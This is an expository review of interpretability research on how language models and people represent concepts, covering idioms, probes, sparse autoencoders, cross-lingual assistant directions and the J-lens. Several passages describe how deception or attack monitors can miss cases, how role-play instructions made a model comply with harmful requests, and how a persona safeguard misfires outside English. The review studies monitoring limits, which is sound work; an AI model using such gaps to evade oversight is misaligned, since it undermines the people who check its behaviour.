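Each noun matches mainly its own verb. If all idioms shared a direction in this head, "bucket" would also match "missed" and "faced" well, so the result counts against a general idiom detector here. It doesn't rule out a direction for figurative language somewhere else in the model. The match isn't specific to the exact idiom, though. When "buckets" or "pail" replaced "bucket", the average dot product with "kicked" was still 66, so something else must distinguish "kicked the bucket" from "kicked the pail".

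Gomes suggests that the model works out an idiom only at its last token because earlier computation would be wasted if the idiom did not appear. However, Miletić and Schulte im Walde describe an experiment by Haviv and colleagues in which versions of GPT-2 correctly predicted the last token of 45% to 48% of about 800 idioms. A model could therefore predict "beans" after "spill the" before it has represented anything about secrets. The method would also miss a figurative meaning that formed at "the" but did not affect the activation at "beans".

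*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the model's predictions instead. It used 245 idioms that also make sense literally, in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model interprets this figuratively, it should continue with a word like "old" or "sick", and if literally, with one like "angry" or "mad". For each idiom, the researchers chose 20 tokens that fitted each meaning and added up the probabilities in each set.

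They then replaced the output of one part of one layer with its average over all the idiom sentences, but only at the idiom's tokens. In Llama 3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, replacing the attention output of layer 1 lowered the total probability of the figurative tokens by 0.30 and raised that of the literal tokens by 0.16. Replacing the outputs of early MLPs also weakened the figurative meaning. Replacements from layer 4 onwards had almost no effect. The same replacements at layer 1 affected plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so" much less, so this layer matters particularly for idioms. The MLP in layer 0 mattered for every kind of sentence.

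Oh and colleagues also copied the outputs of the early MLPs and 20 selected heads from the idiom into "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, the total for the figurative tokens rose by 0.17 and the total for the literal tokens fell by 0.29, while copying random parts changed either total by less than 0.01. The copied outputs could thus make the model treat kicking a container somewhat like dying. But the standard deviations were 0.49 and 0.58, so the transfer must have worked far better for some idioms than for others.

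### The literal meaning survives

Information about the idiom can reach the token where the model makes its prediction either directly, when that token attends to the idiom, or indirectly, through "because", the token after the idiom. Oh and colleagues separated the two routes by inserting activations from a figurative or a literal paraphrase. To isolate the direct route, they changed the activations at the idiom's tokens but restored the original activation at "because". The table gives the largest change in probability at any layer.

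| Route and inserted paraphrase | Figurative tokens | Literal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Through "because", figurative | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Through "because", literal | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Direct, figurative | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Direct, literal | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Inserting the figurative paraphrase removes the literal meaning from a route, and inserting the literal paraphrase removes the figurative meaning. On the direct route, removing the literal meaning lowered the score of the literal tokens by 0.25, while removing the figurative meaning lowered that of the figurative tokens by only 0.10. So the idiom's tokens still carry a good deal of literal information.

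Oh and colleagues also conclude that the route through "because" favours the figurative meaning. The evidence for this is weaker, since removing either meaning there caused about the same drop, 0.09 or 0.10. A separate comparison supports the conclusion better. After layer 4, the activation at "because" resembled the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one.

Context affects the balance between the literal and figurative meanings early, but doesn't prevent the figurative meaning from forming. After "The vending machine ate his coins", "kick the bucket" should be read literally. Yet replacing the MLP output of layer 1 lowered the probability of the figurative tokens by up to 0.33, so this layer had been promoting them. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the balance towards the literal meaning. This sequence resembles Swinney's result for "bugs", in which the wrong meaning was active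 only briefly. The figures include only cases in which context moved the model's predictions the right way, so they don't show how often the model resolves an idiom correctly.

The pattern held in three other models from the Llama and Qwen families, with up to 8 billion parameters. A probe that reads the activation at "beans" may therefore detect both the idiomatic meaning (a secret) and the literal one (food), in proportions that depend on the layer. A probe that reads the activation at the next token may detect more of the idiomatic meaning.

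### Is an idiom represented like its paraphrase?

If a model represents concepts independently of wording, "spill the beans" and "reveal a secret" should produce similar states. The similarity of 0.6 between "a piece of cake" and "easy" suggests that idioms and their paraphrases do so to some extent, although "a slice of cake" was also fairly close to "easy".

Older models often represented a phrase by its individual words more than by its meaning as a whole. Miletić and Schulte im Walde cite a finding that the representations of compounds were further from those of their synonyms when the compound's meaning was less obvious from its parts. For example, "fairy tale" would be further from "fable" than "birth rate" is from "fertility rate". In another study, models' similarity scores for pairs of phrases correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 overall, but at only about 0.2 for reversed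 pairs like "law school" and "school law". Idioms in a model called BART clustered by wording and grammar rather than by figurative meaning. Many of these studies averaged the activations of all the words in a phrase, and averaging alone makes phrases with shared words look alike.

*IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 newer embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. For each of 107 idioms, the collection contains 40 texts that use the phrase literally, 20 that use it figuratively, 20 that replace it with an explanation, and 20 that express the same idea independently. Given a new figurative use of "spill the beans", a perfect system would first rank the 60 texts with the figurative meaning, including those about revealed secrets that don't use the phrase. Given a literal use, it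 would rank the 40 literal texts first.

The main score is the share of correct texts among the top 60 results for a figurative query, or the top 40 for a literal one. With the usual settings, the best embedding model scored 37.5%. BM25, a standard search method that only matches words, scored 36.0%, and 49.2% when it searched for the idiom alone.

These scores are easier to interpret next to what some simple strategies would achieve, assuming equal numbers of figurative and literal queries:

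| Strategy | Figurative query | Literal query | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the phrase and ignore its meaning | 20/60 = 33% | 40/60 = 67% | 50% |
| Also separate literal from figurative uses, but find no paraphrases | 20/60 = 33% | 40/40 = 100% | 67% |
| Find everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |

BM25's 49.2% is almost exactly the score expected from the first strategy. The embedding models improved by an average of 22 percentage points when Hashiloni and colleagues specified which phrase mattered and averaged the query's numbers only over that phrase. The best model then reached 59.1%, and training on other idioms raised the best score to 60.7%. But all of these scores are below the 67% that a system could get without connecting any idiom to a paraphrase. A system could also do well on the benchmark's second measure without making that connection, because the measure considers only the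 top ten results and the 20 figurative uses of the phrase are enough to fill them.

The overall scores therefore don't show whether the models represent idioms and their paraphrases alike. A model might find many paraphrases and still confuse literal with figurative uses. Scores for the paraphrases alone would show whether the representations are alike.

The large gain from focusing on the phrase matters for probes because they often use an average over all the tokens of a text. "Spill the beans" may contribute only three of several hundred tokens to that average, so a probe could find little trace of the idiom even if the model understands it perfectly.

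## Do concepts divide the world the way words do?

English speakers divide small containers into bottles and jars, while the Chinese word *ping* covers bottles and many jars. In 1999, Barbara Malt and colleagues showed pictures of 60 common containers to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. The three groups grouped the containers differently by name. But when they sorted them by similarity, they largely agreed, so their concepts were more alike than their vocabularies.

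The second claim in the matching assumption was that a model's state has the same boundaries as the human term. Malt's result suggests that a person's own concept may not have those boundaries either. Words may do more to shape the concept of deception than that of a container, because people can see and handle containers whatever they call them, but nobody can see deception.

Speakers of one language also use different names for things they recognise equally well. *Naming in a multilingual context* collected names for 663 pictures from speakers of Kannada, a language of India. On average, 91% of responses fitted the intended concept, but only 71% of people gave the most common name.

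### Categories made up for a purpose

Some categories have no word. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of things to take from one's home during a fire, such as children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. Members of ordinary categories tend to share several properties, so an animal with feathers probably also flies and builds nests. Children and stereos share almost nothing except that people would want to save them. People form such categories when they have a goal.

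Barsalou compared nine of these ad hoc categories with nine ordinary ones, such as fruit and furniture. Students agreed about as much on which members were typical of the ad hoc categories as they did for the ordinary ones. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.56 for ad hoc categories and 0.50 for ordinary ones. Ad hoc categories also had borderline cases. In an earlier experiment, Barsalou picked eight items whose membership was probably unclear, such as moving from Las Vegas to Reno as a way to escape being killed by the Mafia. Students split almost evenly on five of them.

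The two kinds of category differed when people had to come up with members themselves. Twenty students each wrote down the first four that came to mind:

| | Ordinary | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers per category | 20 | 37 |
| Students who gave the most popular answer | 84% | 56% |

Barsalou concluded that memory contains strong links from "fruit" to "apple" but few from an ad hoc category to its members. People judge typicality by comparing each candidate with the category's concept, and they can do this even for a category they have just made up. The ad hoc categories may also have had more members, since many things have a smell. Barsalou agreed that this could contribute but pointed out that a few members of ordinary categories came to almost everyone's mind, as one would expect if those members had strong links to the category.

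Some categories that monitors have to detect look ad hoc. A request for malicious code, a question about a company's staff and a request to polish an email to those staff could all be parts of one cyberattack, but they have little else in common. A model might be able to sort such prompts correctly when asked, yet have no internal state that represents the category while it answers them. A probe trained on the category would then have to combine several unrelated states, and could miss any kind of attack that was not in its training data.

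### One word, several concepts

People who share a word may not share a concept. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, then answered the same questions again. They gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most of their answers were not guesses.

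Marti and colleagues then grouped people who answered alike, using a statistical model that allows for this inconsistency and is biased toward fewer groups. They still found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group for animals, and a 13% to 33% chance for politicians.

A larger sample would probably contain more groups. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species they haven't yet seen. Its basic form is

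total = S + [(n − 1)/n] · f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found among n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Many groups with a single member suggest that others remain undiscovered. Suppose 100 people form eight groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12. With a refined version of this formula, the estimates for real words ranged from about 5 to 50.

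In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and their answers fell into similar numbers of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Someone who compares animals by size will answer differently from someone who compares them by habitat, but both may still point to the same birds as finches. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that Americans have a dozen meanings for "finch". Marti and colleagues also note that people may disagree about the word "graceful" rather than about seals. The experiments do show that agreement on clear cases can hide stable differences in what people think matters. People are mostly unaware of these differences. They expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

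Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggested a more radical view, that nobody has stable concepts and people construct every concept anew each time they use it, as they do with a category like "things to save from a fire". Marti and colleagues reply that people answered consistently when asked twice and fell into groups, which counts against the idea that every use is unique. But each person gave both answers in the same session, so the answers don't show whether a person's concept of a finch would stay the same in a different situation.

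Anyone who trains a probe has to choose one version of the concept. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) defined ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, and used GPT-4o to generate and label thousands of examples. They revised the labelling instructions until GPT-4o agreed with human labels on over 90% of at least 360 examples per concept. Students supplied the human labels, and Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that some examples were quite subjective. In one pair, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" counts as ambition and "I need the followers to see this" doesn't, though some people would call both ambitious.

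A probe for ambition in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B classified 91% of new examples correctly. But a probe that used only the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 87%, so the two classes differed mostly in their choice of words. The model's activations can therefore be used to classify examples from one source by one definition of ambition, but people with a different concept of ambition would want a different probe.

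### Labels can shape concepts

The psychologist Gary Lupyan has argued that names change people's concepts, although Malt's result might suggest that people form concepts from experience and add the names later. His label-feedback hypothesis, set out in *Linguistically Modulated Perception and Cognition* (2012), is that seeing an object activates its name, and the name then strengthens the properties typical of the category. Thinking of a chair as "a chair" would therefore make it a little more like other chairs in the person's mind.

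Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, tested whether this makes people's concepts more alike. They created two families of irregular shapes that were easy to tell apart but hard to name. Students practised matching the shapes while hearing either a nonsense name for each family, "talp" or "gek", or a burst of white noise. They then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, placing similar ones close together. A third group arranged the shapes without any practice. For each pair of people in a group, Suffill and colleagues correlated the distances between shapes in their arrangements. A second experiment used distorted circles and squares.

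| Average correlation | Names | Noise | No practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular shapes | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Circles and squares | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

People who had heard the names produced more similar arrangements, although the names added no information to what they could see. In the first experiment, they also put shapes from the same family closer together relative to other shapes, which accounted for the whole difference between the groups. The students who heard names had also spent longer on each practice trial, which could have helped them, but the names still made a difference in the second experiment, where practice times were equal. Still, a correlation of 0.20 is low, so people's arrangements differed considerably.

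People lose detail when they think in categories. Lupyan's research summary, *Some Past and Present Projects*, reports that calling a chair "chair" makes it harder to remember whether one has seen that particular chair.

The evidence that names change what people see is more contested. *Semantic influences on object detection* points out that the supporting experiments paired each word with the same picture many times, so people may have learned to look for a simple visual detail instead of the object. *The label-feedback effect is influenced by target category in visual search* used the name of a broader category, such as weapons, instead of the object's own name, and found that people searched better after hearing it than after white noise.

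Names therefore seem to sharpen people's categories and bring them into closer agreement, without fixing their boundaries. Language models learn mostly from text, so names could influence their concepts more than ours.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe can't reveal how a model divides things up, because a person has already chosen the category. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for categories without labels. It takes an activation h and calculates a strength for each of many features:

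f = ReLU(W·h + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

In the simplest version, training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. The list of directions, called a dictionary, usually has many more entries than the activation has numbers.

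Abdelwahab and colleagues object that developers can't control which concepts this method finds. A developer who needs a detector for envy may not get one. Developers also have to train a new autoencoder on more than a billion examples for each new model.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on a very small language model. The dictionary with 512 features had one that was active on base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so there is no more reason to call "base64" the model's own concept than "digits in base64", just as English words for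 containers are no more correct than Chinese ones.

A narrower feature can also keep a broader one from activating in some cases the broader one would be expected to cover. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma model that seemed to detect words beginning with "s" but was inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active there and included the information about the first letter. They called this effect "feature absorption".

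The penalty on strength explains why it happens. Suppose the direction for "begins with s" is (1, 0), the direction for everything else about "short" is (0, 1), and the activation for "short" is their sum, (1, 1). An autoencoder with directions of length 1 can rebuild this activation perfectly in two ways:

| Active features | Strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Begins with s" (1, 0) and "short" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
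| "Short" alone, pointing along (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second way has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The feature for "s" is then active on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", even though the model still represents the first letter of "short" and a linear probe would find it. A monitor that relied on a feature for deception could fail in the same way if a narrower feature, say for insurance fraud, had absorbed some of the cases. Reading the texts where the deception feature is active wouldn't reveal the problem, because the missing cases aren't among them.

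Two results from 2025 count against researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal the basic units of a model's thinking. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found, and it broke many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into scientist, Germany and famous person. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each had only around 30% of their features in common.

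Two dictionaries can accurately describe the same activations using different features, so neither result means that the features are meaningless. But a feature named "deception" in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has a single state for deception, which was the first claim in the matching assumption.

### Concreteness, valence and other dimensions

Psychologists often place word meanings on scales instead of sorting them into categories. Concreteness, for example, is how far a word refers to something people can perceive, and valence is how positive or negative it is. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, looked for 58 such properties in ten models. Most came from people's ratings or response times, and others, such as word frequency, came from collections of text. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on part of a sample of 4,000 English words and tested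 it on the rest.

Tikhomirova and Wulff gave the models each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", or in 50 real sentences whose activations they averaged. Both kinds of context made all 58 properties easier to read, even when the ratings described isolated words.

The probes read frequency best in early layers, and valence and concreteness in later ones. To compare models, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated the average depth of each property, giving more weight to layers where the probe did better. The order of the properties was similar across models, with correlations above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The peaks were gentle, however. When the words appeared in context, scores stayed at 80% to 90% of their maximum through much of the network.

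No property was easiest to read at the last layer, although many researchers use that layer by default. This finding depends partly on how the probes were scored. Tikhomirova and Wulff used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and subtracted the R² of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. Suppose the real probe has an R² of 0.5 at two layers, while the shuffled one has −0.1 at the first and −0.3 at the second. The layers then score 0.6 and 0.8, although the real probe did equally well at both. For encoders, an older type of model that reads text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best results on this score but 30% on plain R². For models that generate text, the share was below 1% on both measures, so the finding holds for them either way.

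These results suggest that models contain information about graded properties that matter to people and don't follow the boundaries between words. But they don't show that a model has a separate state for each property. Common words tend to be familiar and learned early, so a probe for one of these properties can rely on the others, as Klein's probes for service relied on food. The ratings are also averages, which hide the kind of disagreement that Marti and colleagues found.

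### What languages share inside a model

If a model separates concepts from names, it should be able to use the same state for "child" in every language. There is good evidence that models sometimes do this. Feucht and colleagues moved the meaning of "child" from a Spanish–Italian translation into a Japanese–Chinese one. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the features the model used for smallness and for opposites were the same in all three languages, and it used other features to produce the answer in the right language.

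Findings are less consistent across languages for states that matter to safety. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) cites one finding that the directions for refusing harmful requests are roughly parallel in 14 languages, but another that the English refusal signal carried over only weakly to four African languages.

Their own study concerns the character a chatbot has by default, that of a helpful assistant. An earlier group had defined a direction for it in English, the Assistant Axis. Yoo and colleagues found the equivalent in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model:

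1. Translate 50 questions, and instructions to play 30 different roles, into each language.
2. Collect the model's answers with and without a role, and keep the role-playing answers that another model judges to be fully in character.
3. Average the activations at layer 32 for each kind of answer, and subtract the role-playing average from the default one.

The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It was higher for languages that are common on the web:

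| Share of web pages | Languages | Average similarity to English |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 11 | 0.85 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.78 |
| Under 0.1% | 9 | 0.58 |

Random error explains little of the difference. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, the two English axes had a similarity of 0.969 and the two Swahili axes 0.886. If the errors are independent, two languages with the same underlying direction should reach about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. But two random directions in 5,120 dimensions would almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even the Swahili axis is partly aligned with the English one.

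Systematic errors are harder to exclude. Nobody checked the translations, which came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also played its roles fully in only 38% of answers in the rarest languages, compared with 82% in the most common. But the pattern remained when Yoo and colleagues included all the answers.

Chinese is an exception, because its axis has a similarity of only 0.62 to the English one even though Chinese is common on the web and the model's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the assistant's character in Chinese may include more rule-following, but they couldn't test this without access to the training data.

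The differences in direction between the languages' axes had only a small effect on behaviour. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, along with instructions to play a character who would comply. The model gave clear and useful help 51% of the time. Adding a multiple of the axis to the activations reduced this to 23%, and subtracting one raised it to 58%. Subtracting each language's own axis produced harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more often than subtracting the English axis. Their conclusion that the model has no single representation of the assistant is fair, but the part that languages share seems to account for most of the effect on behaviour.

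The model's position along the axis varied by language, which matters more for a monitor. One proposed safeguard sets a minimum position based on English text and pushes the model back towards the assistant end whenever it falls below. When the model had no role to play, its average position was above this minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore intervene on ordinary answers in those languages, most strongly in the rarest ones.

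## How much of a model's internal state can be read out in words?

Yoo and colleagues could measure the assistant's character in 31 languages only because someone had already picked that concept. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens or phrases without anyone picking a concept first, so it can produce a word that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but a lens detects it in the model's middle layers.

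### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest lens, the logit lens, ranks possible next tokens y by γ(y)·h, where h is an activation from an earlier layer and γ(y) is the vector the model uses to score y at the output. This works near the output, where activations already resemble the final layer's. In much earlier layers, the numbers in an activation have different meanings than they do in the final layer, so many of the top-ranked tokens are fragments such as "vah".

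Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring what the later layers do to an activation. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, works as follows:

1. Change one number in the activation h at position t by a tiny amount. The final activations at t and at every later position change slightly in response.
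2. Divide each of these changes by the change that caused it. The results for all pairs of numbers form a table called the Jacobian. Multiplying it by any small change in h predicts the change in the final activation.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts, which gives one table for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

4. To read an activation, multiply it by J, rescale the result as the model does before its own output, and score every token:

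score(y) = γ(y)·norm(J·h).

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the output vector for "spider" is (1, 0), the one for "web" is (0, 1), and the activation to read is (0, 3). In every context, the later layers copy the second number into first place. In half of the contexts they also leave it in second place, and in the other half they reverse its sign there. Ignoring the rescaling, the scores are:

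| | "spider" | "web" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0 | 3 |
| Jacobian from the first half of contexts | 3 | 3 |
| Jacobian from the second half | 3 | −3 |
| J-lens (average of the two) | 3 | 0 |

The J-lens keeps the effect that all contexts share, because Gurnee and colleagues want to know what an activation disposes the model to say in general. But it misses effects that depend on context. Here the second number moves the score for "web" by 3 in every context, and the J-lens shows none of this.

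Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out what the average means mathematically. If activations followed a normal distribution, J would be the best linear predictor of the average final activation from t onwards. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and the later layers aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, both sources of error grew with distance from the output, which would explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. In many of these pairs, the two positions are close together, so the lens partly predicts the next few tokens. Other pairs involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. A lens built from only the most influential 10% to 20% of positions was better at finding intermediate concepts.

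In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, the top of its list usually contains recognisable concepts, and after that it contains the next token. The early layers may still contain word-level states that the J-lens misses, since detokenization in Llama-2-7B produces such states within the first few layers.

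An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. It does this better than the J-lens, but it tends to miss the intermediate steps. On a question with Mars as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards.

### A small part of the activation controls the report

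Each token has its own J-lens vector, the direction in a layer that raises the token's score most. A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some weighted sum of these vectors can usually reproduce any activation, whatever it represents. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space with two restrictions. It contains only the points

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k·v_k,

where v₁ to v_k are the vectors of any k tokens and no weight c is negative. They usually keep k to 25 or less, because about 25 vectors are active above chance at a typical position. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the rest is the remainder.

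Suppose each activation has two numbers, k = 1, and the three token vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The J-space is then three rays starting at zero. The activation (3, 4) is on the third ray, so it belongs entirely to the J-space. For the activation (5, 1), the nearest point in the J-space is (5, 0), which has 25/26 of the activation's squared length. The activation (−3, −4) has no J-space component.

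Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a model's representation of a concept lies in the J-space. They asked the model "Tell me about" the concept, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. With k = 16, the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the resulting vector's variance.

They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept it had chosen for another. If the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn the activation (5, 1, 7) into (1, 5, 7), leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers when the swap used different parts of the concept vectors, all scaled to the same size.

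| What the swap used | Success |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 88% |
| The J-space components of the concepts | 59% |
| The remainders | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to work through the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues held the J-lens coordinates at their original values, so that the new concept couldn't re-enter the J-space in later layers, the remainders had no effect.

Variance measures the size of a component, not how much information it contains, so this result doesn't mean that 6% of what the model represents can be put into words. The result also follows partly from the method, which selects vectors for their effect on output.

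The effect on silent reasoning is more informative. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps changed the answer as predicted on 70% of 50 two-step questions. They also built directions for the unspoken step without the lens, using a common method for making probes. For China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts, including China. Only about 10% to 15% of a typical direction's variance was in the J-space, but swapping that part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the concept couldn't re-enter the J-space.

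An accurate probe may get most of its signal from a part of the activation that has little effect on the model's answer. The fifth claim in the matching assumption, that behaviour depends on the state, can therefore be false for most of a probe's direction even when the model uses the concept.

The J-lens vectors aren't a complete account of the model's reasoning either. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the readout, especially numbers.

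### Using a concept without naming it

English speakers put adjectives in the right place without thinking of the word "adjective". Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 does something similar. They gave it a passage whose next word should be an adjective, preceded by one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" was among the top ten J-lens tokens anywhere in the passage. When asked what part of speech would come next, it answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three positions in the passage.

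The same happened with the word "past" and a passage that required the past tense. In four more examples, on spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone, the name of the property rarely or never appeared until the model was asked for it. The model's predictions were consistent with the property every time. The model must therefore represent the property in both conditions, but its name becomes available for report only when the task requires it.

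Two larger experiments distinguish between a name being present and the model using it. In one, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". In the other, the model read text with lines of a fixed width, and they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Is the name in the readout? | Does the swap change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
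| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the Spanish text | Yes | No |
| Report the number of characters in a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text and break the line in the right place | No | No |

After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. The third row shows a risk of using a lens as a monitor, since "Spanish" was in the readout while the model wrote Spanish, yet the writing didn't depend on it. The last row shows the opposite problem, since the model used the line's width but no number appeared in the readout.

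Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position had a similarly selective effect. The model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the removal covered enough layers. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read them back.

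Gurnee and colleagues accept that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way and not show up in the J-lens. They can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They also point out that a list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related, and that they can't make sense of some lists.

### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, consider the discovery a landmark, partly because the J-space arose from training without anyone designing it. They also note differences between the two. Signals in the brain's workspace loop back and sustain themselves,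 while a language model passes each activation forward through a fixed number of layers. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else in the activation.

The count of 25 active concepts seems high next to the three or four items that people can hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the method inflates the count, since several tokens can describe one idea. Later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support them. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the readout at once, and one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after it had read the first few. The model was evidently representing the category, which the lens could only express as many individual animals.

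Dehaene and Naccache also comment that a report may not match the process behind it. People often give sincere but false explanations of their own choices. They cite earlier work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it got the answer. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the J-space has the same limitation but say that the evidence is still thin.

### Finding phrases instead of tokens

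The J-lens has one vector per token, so "prompt injection" can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. They had Claude write short passages that led up to each of about 12,700 common words, averaged the model's activations at the end of each word's passages, and used these averages to calculate a direction for each word. The template lens can read "blackmail" only because that word was on the list.

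Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, propose a method that doesn't need a list, called Concept Lens. One of their examples asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken step is "black hole". In Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens continues from there:

1. Propose. Take tokens from the J-lens list as possible first tokens of a phrase. Give the model the original text and one of these tokens, and let it complete the phrase. "Black" might lead to "black hole" and "black coffee".
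2. Represent. Put each candidate into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, followed by "The capital of France is Paris." Average the activations over that unrelated sentence and subtract what they normally contain there. What is left should be the remembered phrase.
3. Score. Use J to convert this vector into its effect on the output, and compare the direction of that effect with the one for the original activation. Rank phrases and single tokens together by similarity.

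The second step is necessary because averaging the tokens' vectors ignores their order, so "admit" and "mitad" would get the same vector. To test it, Gong and colleagues split 500 single-token words into parts, such as "air" and "port" for "airport", and checked whether the new vector was closest to the J-lens vector for the original word. It was in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the parts succeeded in at most 66.8% of cases.

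They then tested the whole method on 2,400 questions with an unspoken phrase, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The method succeeded if the phrase reached the top ten at any of the middle layers. They also tried it with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers. These are averages over the five models:

| | Phrase among the candidates | Phrase in the top ten | In the top ten if supplied as a candidate |
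|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens, 38,400 entries | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
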